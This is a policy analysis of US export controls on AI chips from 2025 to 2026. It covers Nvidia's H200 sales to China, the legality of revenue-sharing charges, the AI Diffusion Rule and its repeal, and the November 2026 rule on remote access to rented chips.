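Nvidia had the most obvious interest. China's share of its revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, met Trump and a group of Republican senators on 3 December 2025, five days before Trump announced the H200 decision. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025) reports that Huang argued restrictions had not slowed China and Chinese customers would no longer accept deliberately weakened chips. Republican Senator John Kennedy skipped the meeting because he did not consider Huang an objective source.

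Nvidia may also have influenced how the rule was written. In January its general counsel, Tim Teter, told officials drafting the H200 terms that he and Huang had met Trump and that "He wants this to go fast", according to Freedom Bunker. If that account is right, the company was passing on the president's wishes to the officials meant to regulate it.

American AI developers have different interests because they compete with Chinese developers and need the same chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for strict enforcement in early 2025, and the January rule helps companies like his by favoring American customers.

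Serving security officials defended the sales. Kessler argued that controls should evolve with technology and that selling the H200 under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. His argument was as much about market share as about weapons. Some former officials objected that the government was trading security decisions for concessions or revenue, after years of refusing to negotiate with China on those terms.

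Trade negotiators could also use the chips in bargaining. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that resuming H20 sales was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. The H200 offer followed Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping that autumn, and Warren and Meeks asked to see the text of any agreement behind it.

Members of both parties in Congress opposed the sales. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over advanced chip exports, although the White House opposed the bill (Roll Call, 2026). The former congressman writing in Townhall gives a reason to hesitate about such controls. In 1998 he voted to control commercial satellites as if they were weapons, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without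 American parts, which they advertised as free of the US rules. His example is a fair warning about worldwide controls, but a weaker one about restricting sales to China, which was already trying to replace American chips.

Public opinion is harder to assess. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from that month's elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But a voter worried about jobs or electricity bills could have given the same answer as one worried about China. Warren told a Senate hearing that she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. Few people would tell a pollster that they wanted this, but the same people might well be divided over whether Alibaba should be able to buy a chip first sold in 2024. A poll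 that asks only about the Chinese military is therefore weak evidence of support for a general ban.

### Whether the government may take a share

The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Critics argue that the government imposes such a tax when it takes 15 per cent of Nvidia's and AMD's Chinese sales in return for letting them export. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the services the ship had used. A percentage of chip sales is open to the same objection, because it also depends on the value of the goods. The 2018 law that authorises the controls also forbids the government to charge for processing a licence application.

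The argument that the money is not a tax because the companies agreed to pay it is not very convincing if they could not get a licence otherwise. The 25 per cent charge on the H200 is easier to defend, because customs officials collect it when the chip enters the United States and the Constitution allows import duties. But if an H200 enters the country only because the licensing rule makes it stop there on the way to China, a court might treat the charge as an export tax. The question may never reach a court, because the companies best placed to sue are the ones that pay the charge, and they would rather have the sales.

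Even a lawful charge could weaken the security case for the controls, because a laboratory that would use an H200 to design missiles can do so whether or not the US Treasury has received 25 per cent of the price. The payment doesn't make a dangerous chip safe to sell, and there is no security reason to charge for a chip that is already safe to sell.

The charge could still reduce the danger a little by raising the price. If H200s sell for $30,000 each, a Chinese company with $10 billion can buy about 333,000. If Nvidia passes on the whole 25 per cent duty, the price rises to $37,500 and the company can buy only about 267,000, or 20 per cent fewer. This argument would justify a duty set by how many chips China can safely have, but it doesn't explain why the rate was 15 per cent for the H20 and 25 per cent for the H200. A cap on numbers would do the same without giving the government a financial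 interest in more sales. A flat fee that covered the cost of testing would also avoid that conflict of interest.

### Whether controls can be bargaining chips

Trading away a control need not be cynical. Countries that sign arms treaties give up weapons they consider useful for their security because the other side does the same. If China agreed to let inspectors check that certain data centres did no military work, the United States could reasonably sell chips to them, because the inspections would reduce the danger that justified the ban.

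Rare-earth magnets are a mixed case, since both carmakers and makers of fighter aircraft need them. A promise to buy soybeans would not reduce the danger from Chinese weapons. A government that allowed chip sales in exchange for that promise would be putting farm incomes ahead of a risk it had called serious enough to justify burdening Chinese hospitals and universities. Those hospitals and universities could fairly ask whether the burden had ever been necessary.

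If Chinese officials conclude from the bargaining that withholding magnets brought back the H20, they have a reason to withhold something again when they want a better chip. Allies also draw conclusions from American chip sales, which the Dutch trade minister has complained about.

A government can negotiate over controls and still justify them on security grounds if it says in advance what would make a sale safer and accepts only that in return. The January rule includes some such conditions, such as the ban on military users, but the public explanation for the H200 offer mixed them with revenue, market share and good relations with Xi.

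### The resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship with Huang. US officials were already investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Beijing rejected the spying allegation. Huang acknowledged the relationship but denied giving the former executive confidential information or believing she was a spy. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement.

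The affair put the chip sales at the centre of American politics just after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. On 16 November the administration limited Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad. The next day Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and was forming a board committee on national security. It gave no reason for the halt. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* quotes an analyst who thought the timing "says quite a lot". Political pressure probably played a part, but Beijing was already blocking most of the chips, and the sales Nvidia gave up had made up only about 2 per cent of its quarterly revenue.

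Nvidia reinstated Huang within 11 days, after Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed his case. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump also said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

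That may be correct, but it is a bad way to run a licensing system. The administration decides whether Nvidia may export, collects money when it does, and in this case influenced who would lead the company. Nvidia's chief executive could lobby the president in person. Export controls gave a few officials power over a company that much of the world depends on, and the officials used it for a purpose that had little to do with keeping chips from an army.

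Congress questioned Huang in a closed interview on 1 December. Meeks said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, something Huang had previously denied. The White House had given Huang a memo with guidance on his testimony, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Lawmakers said that Teter, who testified the next day, contradicted Huang on several points. Meeks also said that nobody had really been in charge of compliance at Nvidia.

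At a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He added that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, told him that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The testimony does not establish whether Megaspeed diverted chips.

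### From licence terms to law

A year earlier, Nvidia had been strong enough to defeat a much milder bill. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have let American companies buy AI chips before sellers could offer them to China. Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop it from the annual defence bill in December 2025. Eastland reports that Banks told Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Weeks later, BIS gave American buyers a similar priority in the January rule, but as a licensing condition that it can withdraw without asking Congress.

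The AI Overwatch Act would limit that freedom. The version that passed the House committee in January would let Congress review advanced chip exports much as it reviews arms sales, and would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). By November the White House had added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres but had not endorsed the bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. Scott approved the act's inclusion in the final defence bill on 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Huang, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

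Congressional review modeled on arms sales might stop fewer exports than its supporters hope. Congress can pass a resolution to block an arms sale, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. Advance notice may matter more. With it, legislators could have questioned the applications from Tencent or the two alleged front companies before BIS approved any exports.

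Putting a ban into law would make it harder for a company to lobby it away, but also harder for officials to correct, as President Clinton found with the supercomputer controls in 2001. A ban on Blackwell chips that expired after two years unless Congress renewed it would reduce the second problem, because its supporters would have to show that the danger still justified it.

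## The AI Diffusion Rule: limits on most of the world, 2025 to 2026

A Chinese company that cannot buy AI chips in Shanghai can try to buy them through a subsidiary in a country the United States does not restrict. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by requiring a licence for AI chips sent anywhere in the world. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, also limited how much compute most countries could buy. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and BIS repealed it in November 2026.

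The rule never operated, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. But its text shows, in exact figures, what a worldwide restriction would require of countries that pose no threat.

### Three groups of countries

| Group | Members | Terms for buying AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | Companies based there generally need no individual licence, but must certify that they will not pass the chips on |
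| Middle | More than 100 other countries | BIS presumes approval until the country has used up its allowance, then refuses |
| Restricted | Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

BIS chose the 18 favoured partners because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. The second criterion concerns political alignment more than danger. BIS did not explain why any particular country had failed to meet either criterion.

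Each middle-group country had a total allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to just under 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. If a government gave Washington suitable security assurances, its allowance could be raised to as much as double that, or about 100,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) was set up to list such countries, but it listed none in January 2025.

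Every country had the same allowance, whatever its size. India, with over 1.4 billion people, could have bought one H100 for roughly every 29,000 residents, while Iceland could have bought one for every eight. BIS described the uniform figure as a default, but it is hard to defend as a fair share because it ignores population.

Most middle-group countries would never have reached the limit. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s would cost $1.5 billion, and they draw more than 60 megawatts before cooling. The allowance would mainly have constrained countries planning very large data centres. The others would mainly have faced paperwork and the knowledge that Washington had ranked them below its preferred partners.

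BIS's own forecasts cast doubt on its claim that buyers in the middle group could still develop any AI model short of the most advanced. For companies with a special authorisation, BIS published estimates of the computing power needed to train a model about a year behind the best. These rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000. A country's whole allowance would have covered the early 2025 estimate, but less than a sixth of the 2027 one.

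### Why BIS wanted to license the whole world

BIS's main reason for the rule was diversion. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and argued that chips could be stolen or diverted even in an allied country with strict export laws. If every large sale needed a licence or a certificate, officials would know where the chips were and could attach conditions to the sale.

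The rule also had a broader aim than earlier ones, which were meant to keep even small numbers of chips from dangerous buyers. BIS now wanted to control any collection of chips large enough to train the most advanced models, whoever owned it, because it feared such models would help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons.

BIS restricted model weights for the same reason. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals the file can copy them. Exporting the weights of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations would have needed a licence, which BIS would normally have refused outside the favoured group. It exempted published models and unpublished models less capable than the best published one. The second exemption would have raised the limit automatically as open models improved, whereas officials had to keep revising the old supercomputer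 thresholds.

Diversion is a good reason to require licences, but a weaker reason to limit how many chips a country can buy. Suppose a hospital group in Poland and a front company for a Chinese laboratory both order 5,000 chips. Officials reviewing both orders have some chance of telling them apart. An allowance does not help them do so, and once Poland has used it up, they must refuse the hospital group even if they are certain its order is genuine.

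BIS had two answers to this. A limit reduces how many chips can leak through any one country if officials are deceived, as they often will be. It also gives companies that want more chips a reason to accept strict security measures, which make exports safer, while taking a share of Nvidia's sales does not.

A third reason was to preserve American leadership in AI, which BIS treated as a security interest in itself. People in Nairobi or São Paulo have no obvious reason to accept a limit on that ground. BIS left them free to use even the most advanced American models over the internet, so the rule would have burdened them much less than a ban on AI. But they would have been using systems that others owned and could withdraw.

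### How much a large cloud company could build abroad

A company based in the United States or a favoured country could apply to BIS for universal validated end-user status. This single authorisation would have let it build data centres anywhere outside the restricted countries without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled computing power in the United States and the favoured countries, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

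Suppose an American company owns one million H100s and no other controlled chips:

- At least 500,000 must stay in the United States.
- Up to 500,000 may go abroad, but only 250,000 of these may go to middle-group countries.
- No single middle-group country may receive more than 70,000, so the company needs at least four of them to place all 250,000.

One company could therefore install 70,000 chips in a country whose own buyers could obtain a total of only 50,000 under ordinary licences. BIS counted only licensed chips against this national allowance, so the company's chips would apparently not have reduced it. Five such companies could have installed 350,000 chips, seven times the allowance.

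The percentage limits also favoured companies that were already large. A cloud company with 20,000 chips could have placed only 1,400 in any one middle-group country under this authorisation. Because each limit was a share of the company's total, a company already at 7 per cent in India would have had to add 93,000 chips elsewhere to install another 7,000 there.

Companies from the middle group could seek national validated end-user status. It allowed each company about 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, 100,000 by the end of that year and 320,000 in 2027, and these did not count against the country's allowance. Under these limits, an Indian company could soon have owned more chips in India than the American company with a million chips was allowed to own there. But the Indian company could qualify only if India had reached an arrangement with the United States, and it could lose its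 status if either government withdrew.

Diplomacy would therefore have largely determined whether the rule concentrated compute in American hands. Companies in a country that had no arrangement with the US government would have shared the ordinary allowance while American cloud companies built data centers there. An arrangement could have let local companies compete, though on terms set by the US government. The AI Now Institute's concern that control over scarce chips strengthens already dominant companies is especially relevant here, because the regulations themselves would have given those companies the advantage.

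A local developer could not have got around this by renting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions barred validated companies from training the most advanced unpublished models in middle-group countries without its permission, or from renting chips anywhere to middle-group companies for that purpose. An Indian developer could have used an American company's data centre in Mumbai to run or adapt a model, but not to train an unpublished model that rivalled the best American systems.

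BIS could defend the privilege by pointing to the duties attached to it. A validated company had to:

- meet the US government's strict "FedRAMP High" standard for cloud security, with an outside assessor attesting to this every year
- report twice a year on how many controlled chips it had and where
- vet staff with unescorted access to its data centres, and keep guards on patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response
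- have no ties to the armed forces or military intelligence services of restricted countries
- stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies
- make sure that nobody used its chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other abuses of human rights

These duties would probably have made theft and diversion harder. Inspectors can also check five large companies more easily than 500 small ones. The human-rights condition went further than most chip controls, which deny technology to abusive governments but require little of the companies that keep access to it.

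The duties did not, however, limit a company's power over its customers. The company could still charge what it liked, turn away local universities and close a data centre when its plans changed. If a country's arrangement with Washington broke down, BIS could also withdraw the company's permission to operate there. A ministry or bank that relied on the company's data centre would therefore have had a strong reason to avoid quarrelling with the United States. Microsoft can also afford annual audits and round-the-clock site security more easily than a regional cloud company can.

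BIS could have offered the same status to any company that met the standards, whether or not its government had an arrangement with Washington. This would have kept most of the security benefit with less concentration, but BIS would have lost some influence over those governments, which may be why it did not do so.

### The exemption for small orders

The rule restricted small buyers far less. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), a single recipient outside the restricted countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) each calendar year without a licence. These chips did not count against the national allowance. Over three years, one university could have bought about 5,100 H100s this way, a tenth of what its country could obtain through ordinary licences.

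This exemption would have covered nearly all university groups and hospitals, and most young companies. A research group that wanted 800 chips would have needed only to certify that it was within the limit. BIS required sellers to notify it of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, so it would have had some warning of larger orders. BIS offered no such exemption to buyers in China, where it regarded even a few chips as a military risk.

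The conditions could still have hindered some harmless buyers. The exemption covered only chips that an exporter sent directly to the recipient, not sales through distributors. A small laboratory that normally orders from a local reseller would have had to find a supplier willing to deal with it directly, or the reseller would have needed a licence. Wealthy universities could have managed this more easily than poor ones.

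Smugglers might also have used the exemption. Thirty front companies buying 1,700 chips each would have collected 51,000 in a year, more than a country's three-year allowance. But examining every small order would have burdened thousands of researchers to catch perhaps a few dozen smugglers. A narrower remedy would have been to check who controls new companies that order close to the limit.

### Who objected and who defended the rule

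The rule put ten of the European Union's 27 members on the favoured list and left out the other 17. Goods normally move freely within the EU, but a company moving H100s from Berlin to Warsaw might have needed American permission.

The European Commission welcomed the decision not to enforce the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, saying that EU countries "represent an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk". He wanted them all to be able to buy advanced chips without limits. The Commission could fairly complain that the rule divided EU countries, but a country's membership of the EU does not by itself prove that its customs service can stop smugglers.

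Officials or companies in Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India also complained or sought better terms. All four countries had reason to be surprised. Poland is in NATO and hosts American troops, yet BIS placed it below Ireland, which is not a member. Switzerland already had Alps, a research supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia has one of its largest research centres in Israel. India had courted American technology companies for years and received the same allowance as countries a thousandth of its size. BIS may have had good reasons, such as weak controls on re-exports in some of these countries, but it didn't publish them, so outsiders couldn't check or correct them.

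Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Nvidia and its competitor AMD argued that countries facing limits might turn to China for their AI technology. According to ABC News, Microsoft president Brad Smith told a Senate hearing that the rule had given 120 countries reason to doubt whether the United States would supply their AI.

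Smith's opposition is evidence that the rule would not simply have benefited large American cloud companies, since Microsoft was an obvious candidate for the widest authorisation. A company can gain an advantage over foreign competitors and still lose business overall, because the same limits restrict where it can build and make its customers nervous. The rule might have increased American companies' share of a smaller market.

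American industry was divided over the rule. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* notes that some AI companies publicly supported it. One was Anthropic, which wanted BIS to lower the limit for small orders to make smuggling harder. This position fit Anthropic's support for strict controls on China, but it also fit its commercial interests, since the rule let it sell access to its models almost everywhere while making it harder for foreign competitors to train their own.

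Supporters could fairly say that critics exaggerated the burden. Most countries would have stayed below their allowance, most researchers would have been exempt, and the rule included published procedures for companies and governments to get more chips. The supporters' case was weakest on consent, because the US government had decided how much compute more than 100 countries could buy, and most of them had no part in the decision.

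### From non-enforcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with other countries. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS promised a replacement that would share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while denying it to adversaries.

Rescinding the rule took another 18 months. On 26 August 2026 the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile still contained the 25, 7 and 50 per cent limits. Officials had promised not to enforce them, which spared countries the rule's burdens, but a company planning a data centre to last 15 years could not be sure that a later administration would keep that promise.

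In the meantime the administration considered another way of sorting buyers, by the size of their orders. A draft that the Commerce Department circulated in early 2026 would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Buyers of more chips would have had to accept American inspections. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States, and its government would have had to negotiate with Washington. The department withdrew the draft in March, and an official called it only an early version.

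That draft would have met one of Poland's objections by dropping the fixed list of favoured countries. Inspections have a clear security purpose, but an obligation to invest in the United States doesn't make a data centre in Warsaw more secure. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly already agreed to match each dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with one spent in America. Rich governments can afford such terms, but a poorer country might find them harder to meet than the Diffusion Rule's allowance, which did not charge for access.

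BIS finally repealed the Diffusion Rule as part of its new rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The repeal removed, among other things, the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the special status for validated data centres and the exemption for small orders (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). A university in Brazil, where the new rule requires licences for non-American buyers, can therefore no longer use the small-order exemption.

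### What critics and supporters predicted

BIS wrote in November 2026 that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", The Vanguard USA reports. No country ran out of its allowance, and no cloud company had to move chips to stay within its quotas. The objections, the long uncertainty and the repeal are documented, but the claims about diversion, China's gains and the power of cloud companies remain forecasts.

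The forecast that the rule would have reduced smuggling is plausible. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips diverted to China by the end of 2025 equals more than 13 national allowances. Smugglers could hardly have moved that many through one or two middle-group countries under ordinary licences. But they could have spread their purchases over more countries, used the exemption for small orders or bribed someone at a validated data centre. Some of the chips were also diverted before the rule existed. The estimate shows that BIS was responding to a real problem, but it does not show how much of that problem the rule would have solved.

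Nvidia's warning that countries would turn to China looks weaker, at least for the first few years. Huawei's output was still small and Chinese companies were short of chips themselves, so China could have supplied a few showcase projects abroad but not replaced Nvidia in 100 countries. By the 2030s, China might have had more to offer, and governments that remembered the limits might have been more willing to buy from it.

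The reason the rule failed is also uncertain. The Trump administration cited complaints from industry and foreign governments, but it reversed many of its predecessor's policies, so the rule might have survived under a different president. Still, the rule's design gave few people a reason to defend it. It imposed visible limits on more than 100 governments and some of the most influential companies in America, while its main benefit, a lower risk of diversion and attack, would have been shared among many and almost impossible to observe. BIS could have given populous countries larger allowances and negotiated the list before publishing it. Either change would have removed a reasonable complaint without supplying chips to any smuggler who could not already get them.

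## The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule also introduced restrictions, aimed mainly at chip rentals. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them from a data centre in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes such rentals to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as legal until BIS acted, though BIS now claims that some were already illegal.

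The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Its first part requires a licence for AI chips sent to any foreign data centre that provides a lot of compute to companies from restricted countries. The second part requires a licence for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient is American or has an American ultimate parent.

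### The limit on renting to Chinese companies

Under the first part, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. The number is smaller for newer chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300s are enough.

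An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because BIS adds up the compute at sites that share resources and workloads. It is less clear whether BIS also adds customers together. WilmerHale describes the limit as applying to what "companies" in restricted countries receive, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to a single company. If BIS adds customers together, 20 Chinese start-ups renting 40 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit, but if it counts each company separately, none of them would come close.

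The limit is low for a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models. By BIS's estimate in the Diffusion Rule, training a model about a year behind the best will take 422 times the limit in 2027. A limit ten times higher would still have forced a Chinese developer to spread such a project over more than 40 unconnected data centres. But BIS also wants to prevent Chinese companies from running advanced models for military or intelligence work, and a few hundred chips are enough for a good deal of that work. The low limit makes more sense for this second aim, though it also applies to many more civilian customers.

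Renting chips is safer than selling them in one respect, because a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer that turns out to work for the Chinese army, while nobody in Washington can switch off a chip in Shanghai that Nvidia sold under licence. This is a reason to permit some rentals where officials would refuse a sale. But the advantage disappears once the customer has trained a model and downloaded it, because the operator can't take the model back. BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case, so its officials can consider this difference, but it has not committed to treating rentals more leniently.

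### What suppliers must find out about their customers' customers

A server supplier in California cannot directly see who rents time on its machines in Johor. BIS therefore expects it to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt, get a licence or give up the sale.

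Suppliers have to check more than the names on their rental contracts. According to BIS, as quoted by Holland & Knight, the control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a company from a restricted one, or provides models to it. Suppose a French start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to build a translation model for a Chinese carmaker. The supplier may need a licence if it knows about the arrangement, even though neither the start-up nor the data centre is Chinese.

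BIS has good reason to look past the first customer, because a Chinese laboratory could otherwise hire a foreign intermediary to do its training. But the French company must now explain its business to the data centre, which must explain it to the supplier, and each of them may find it cheaper to refuse the work. Data centres may drop customers that BIS has never listed, as the American suppliers in the New York Fed's study did, and in this case some of those customers would not be Chinese.

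Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give data centres the right to the information they now need from customers. An operator without that right has to persuade the customer to reveal its owners and clients, or end a contract that was lawful when both sides signed it.

### Recommendation systems and the 90-day deadline

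BIS exempts compute that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content. ByteDance can therefore rent any number of chips abroad to choose which videos its users see, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS and the system does not generate new content. BIS's reason is that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

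The exemption for recommendation systems is a real attempt to spare harmless uses, and it suggests that officials think they can distinguish between civilian uses. But a Chinese hospital group that rents 800 H100s to look for tumours in scans is not exempt. BIS could argue that recommendation is easier to define and that hospitals' needs vary more. Recommendation isn't obviously easier to police, though, since chips that rank videos can be switched to training a language model. Officials should explain why they accept a report to BIS as a safeguard for online shopping but not for cancer research.

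Data centres that already served companies from restricted countries above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough. Nvidia has said that BIS took more than half a year to review its H200 sales to China. If officials are as slow this time, even an operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline. BIS could prevent this by letting services continue while an application is pending.

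### Licences for five countries and the United Arab Emirates

The second part of the rule concerns the physical diversion of chips. BIS considers this risk unacceptable in the five countries, which have a combined population of about 600 million, and can add other countries without writing a new rule. It has also warned that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system.

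Four of the five countries are in Southeast Asia, where imports of advanced chips rose sharply after the United States tightened its controls on China. National Law Review attributes much of the increase to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, and some probably to diversion. This is a reason to look closely at the region. But BIS's summary of the rule gives no figures for the risk in any of the five countries, so the government of Brazil, the fifth, cannot tell what it would have to improve to get off the list.

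BIS reviews these applications case by case too. According to a second article in National Law Review (2026), the agency considers the effect on US security, the quality of the country's export controls and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A buyer can provide evidence about its own security but can do little about its government's cooperation with BIS.

Holland & Knight report that the rule also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, except where everyone involved in the transaction has prior approval. One advantage of approving organisations rather than whole countries is that a careful buyer can earn approval even if others in its country are careless.

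### A Singapore university orders 500 chips

Suppose a university in Singapore wants 500 H100s for its own research and will not rent them to anyone. Their aggregate TPP is 500 × 15,832, or 7,916,000.

The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders would have covered this purchase, which is about 29 per cent of the yearly limit of 26.9 million TPP.

Under the new rule, the university needs a licence for the same order because the chips are going to Singapore. It would need one even for a single H100. The order is well below 12 million TPP, but that limit applies to the compute that a data centre provides to companies from restricted countries, which in this case is zero, rather than to the chips that one recipient obtains in a year, as the 26.9 million limit did.

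BIS has abolished the exemption for small orders, and the remaining exceptions are unlikely to help a university build a new cluster, since none was designed for that. The second National Law Review article mentions one called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, for companies that develop and produce chips, and several others that apply in some circumstances. The exceptions BIS has usually allowed for such chips serve narrow purposes, such as replacing faulty parts.

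The table compares this order with two others of the same size, on the assumption that no buyer will serve companies from restricted countries.

| Buyer of 500 H100s | Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| University in Singapore | No licence | Licence |
| American company with a data centre in Singapore | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports by the supplier |
| University in Munich | No licence | No licence |

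BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the university never needed the exemption it has now lost. In practice, it could buy the chips without a licence before November and now needs one. BIS may well approve the order, but the university will have to wait for an answer. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, Nvidia's chips become about 27 per cent faster in six months, so a six-month wait would leave the university with hardware noticeably further behind the best. BIS could have spared established universities and hospitals this delay by keeping the exemption for them, since they are easy to identify and have a reputation to lose.

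### Whether BIS had the power to regulate renting

The limit on renting departs from BIS's earlier advice that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to the use of AI chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale takes BIS's support for the bill as a sign that BIS thought it needed new powers, and doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

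BIS answers that it is regulating the chips and what people do with them. This argument is convincing when a supplier ships new servers to a data centre knowing the centre will rent them to Alibaba, because export controls have long depended on how a buyer intends to use the goods.

The legal argument is less convincing when a data centre has owned its chips for a year and then takes on Alibaba as a customer, because nothing crosses a border. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and its regulations do define a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. But on this theory, a foreign company makes something like an export just by signing a rental contract.

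BIS's legal case is weakest when a data centre continues to serve an existing customer. The use of the chips has not changed, and WilmerHale point out that BIS has not identified which prohibition the operator would break by continuing without a licence. The threat of future export restrictions may make operators comply anyway, because a data centre that cannot buy new chips will soon lose its customers.

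BIS also argues that some of these rentals were already illegal. Since 2023, its rules have required a licence to export chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS now says this always included chips for a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the compute. On that interpretation, a supplier that sent 10,000 H100s to a Malaysian data centre in 2024 needed a licence if a Chinese company was to rent 6,000 of them. If the company was to rent only 4,000, the supplier did not need a licence on this ground, though it would need one today.

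BIS has told companies to report themselves if they broke this requirement. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centres contestable. A company that had read BIS's advice on cloud computing could reasonably have thought it was obeying the law. As late as May 2026, BIS told data centres that they could, for the time being, keep using controlled chips they might have received without the required licence (Hogan Lovells, 2026). To encourage honest reports, BIS could promise not to punish companies that relied on its published advice.

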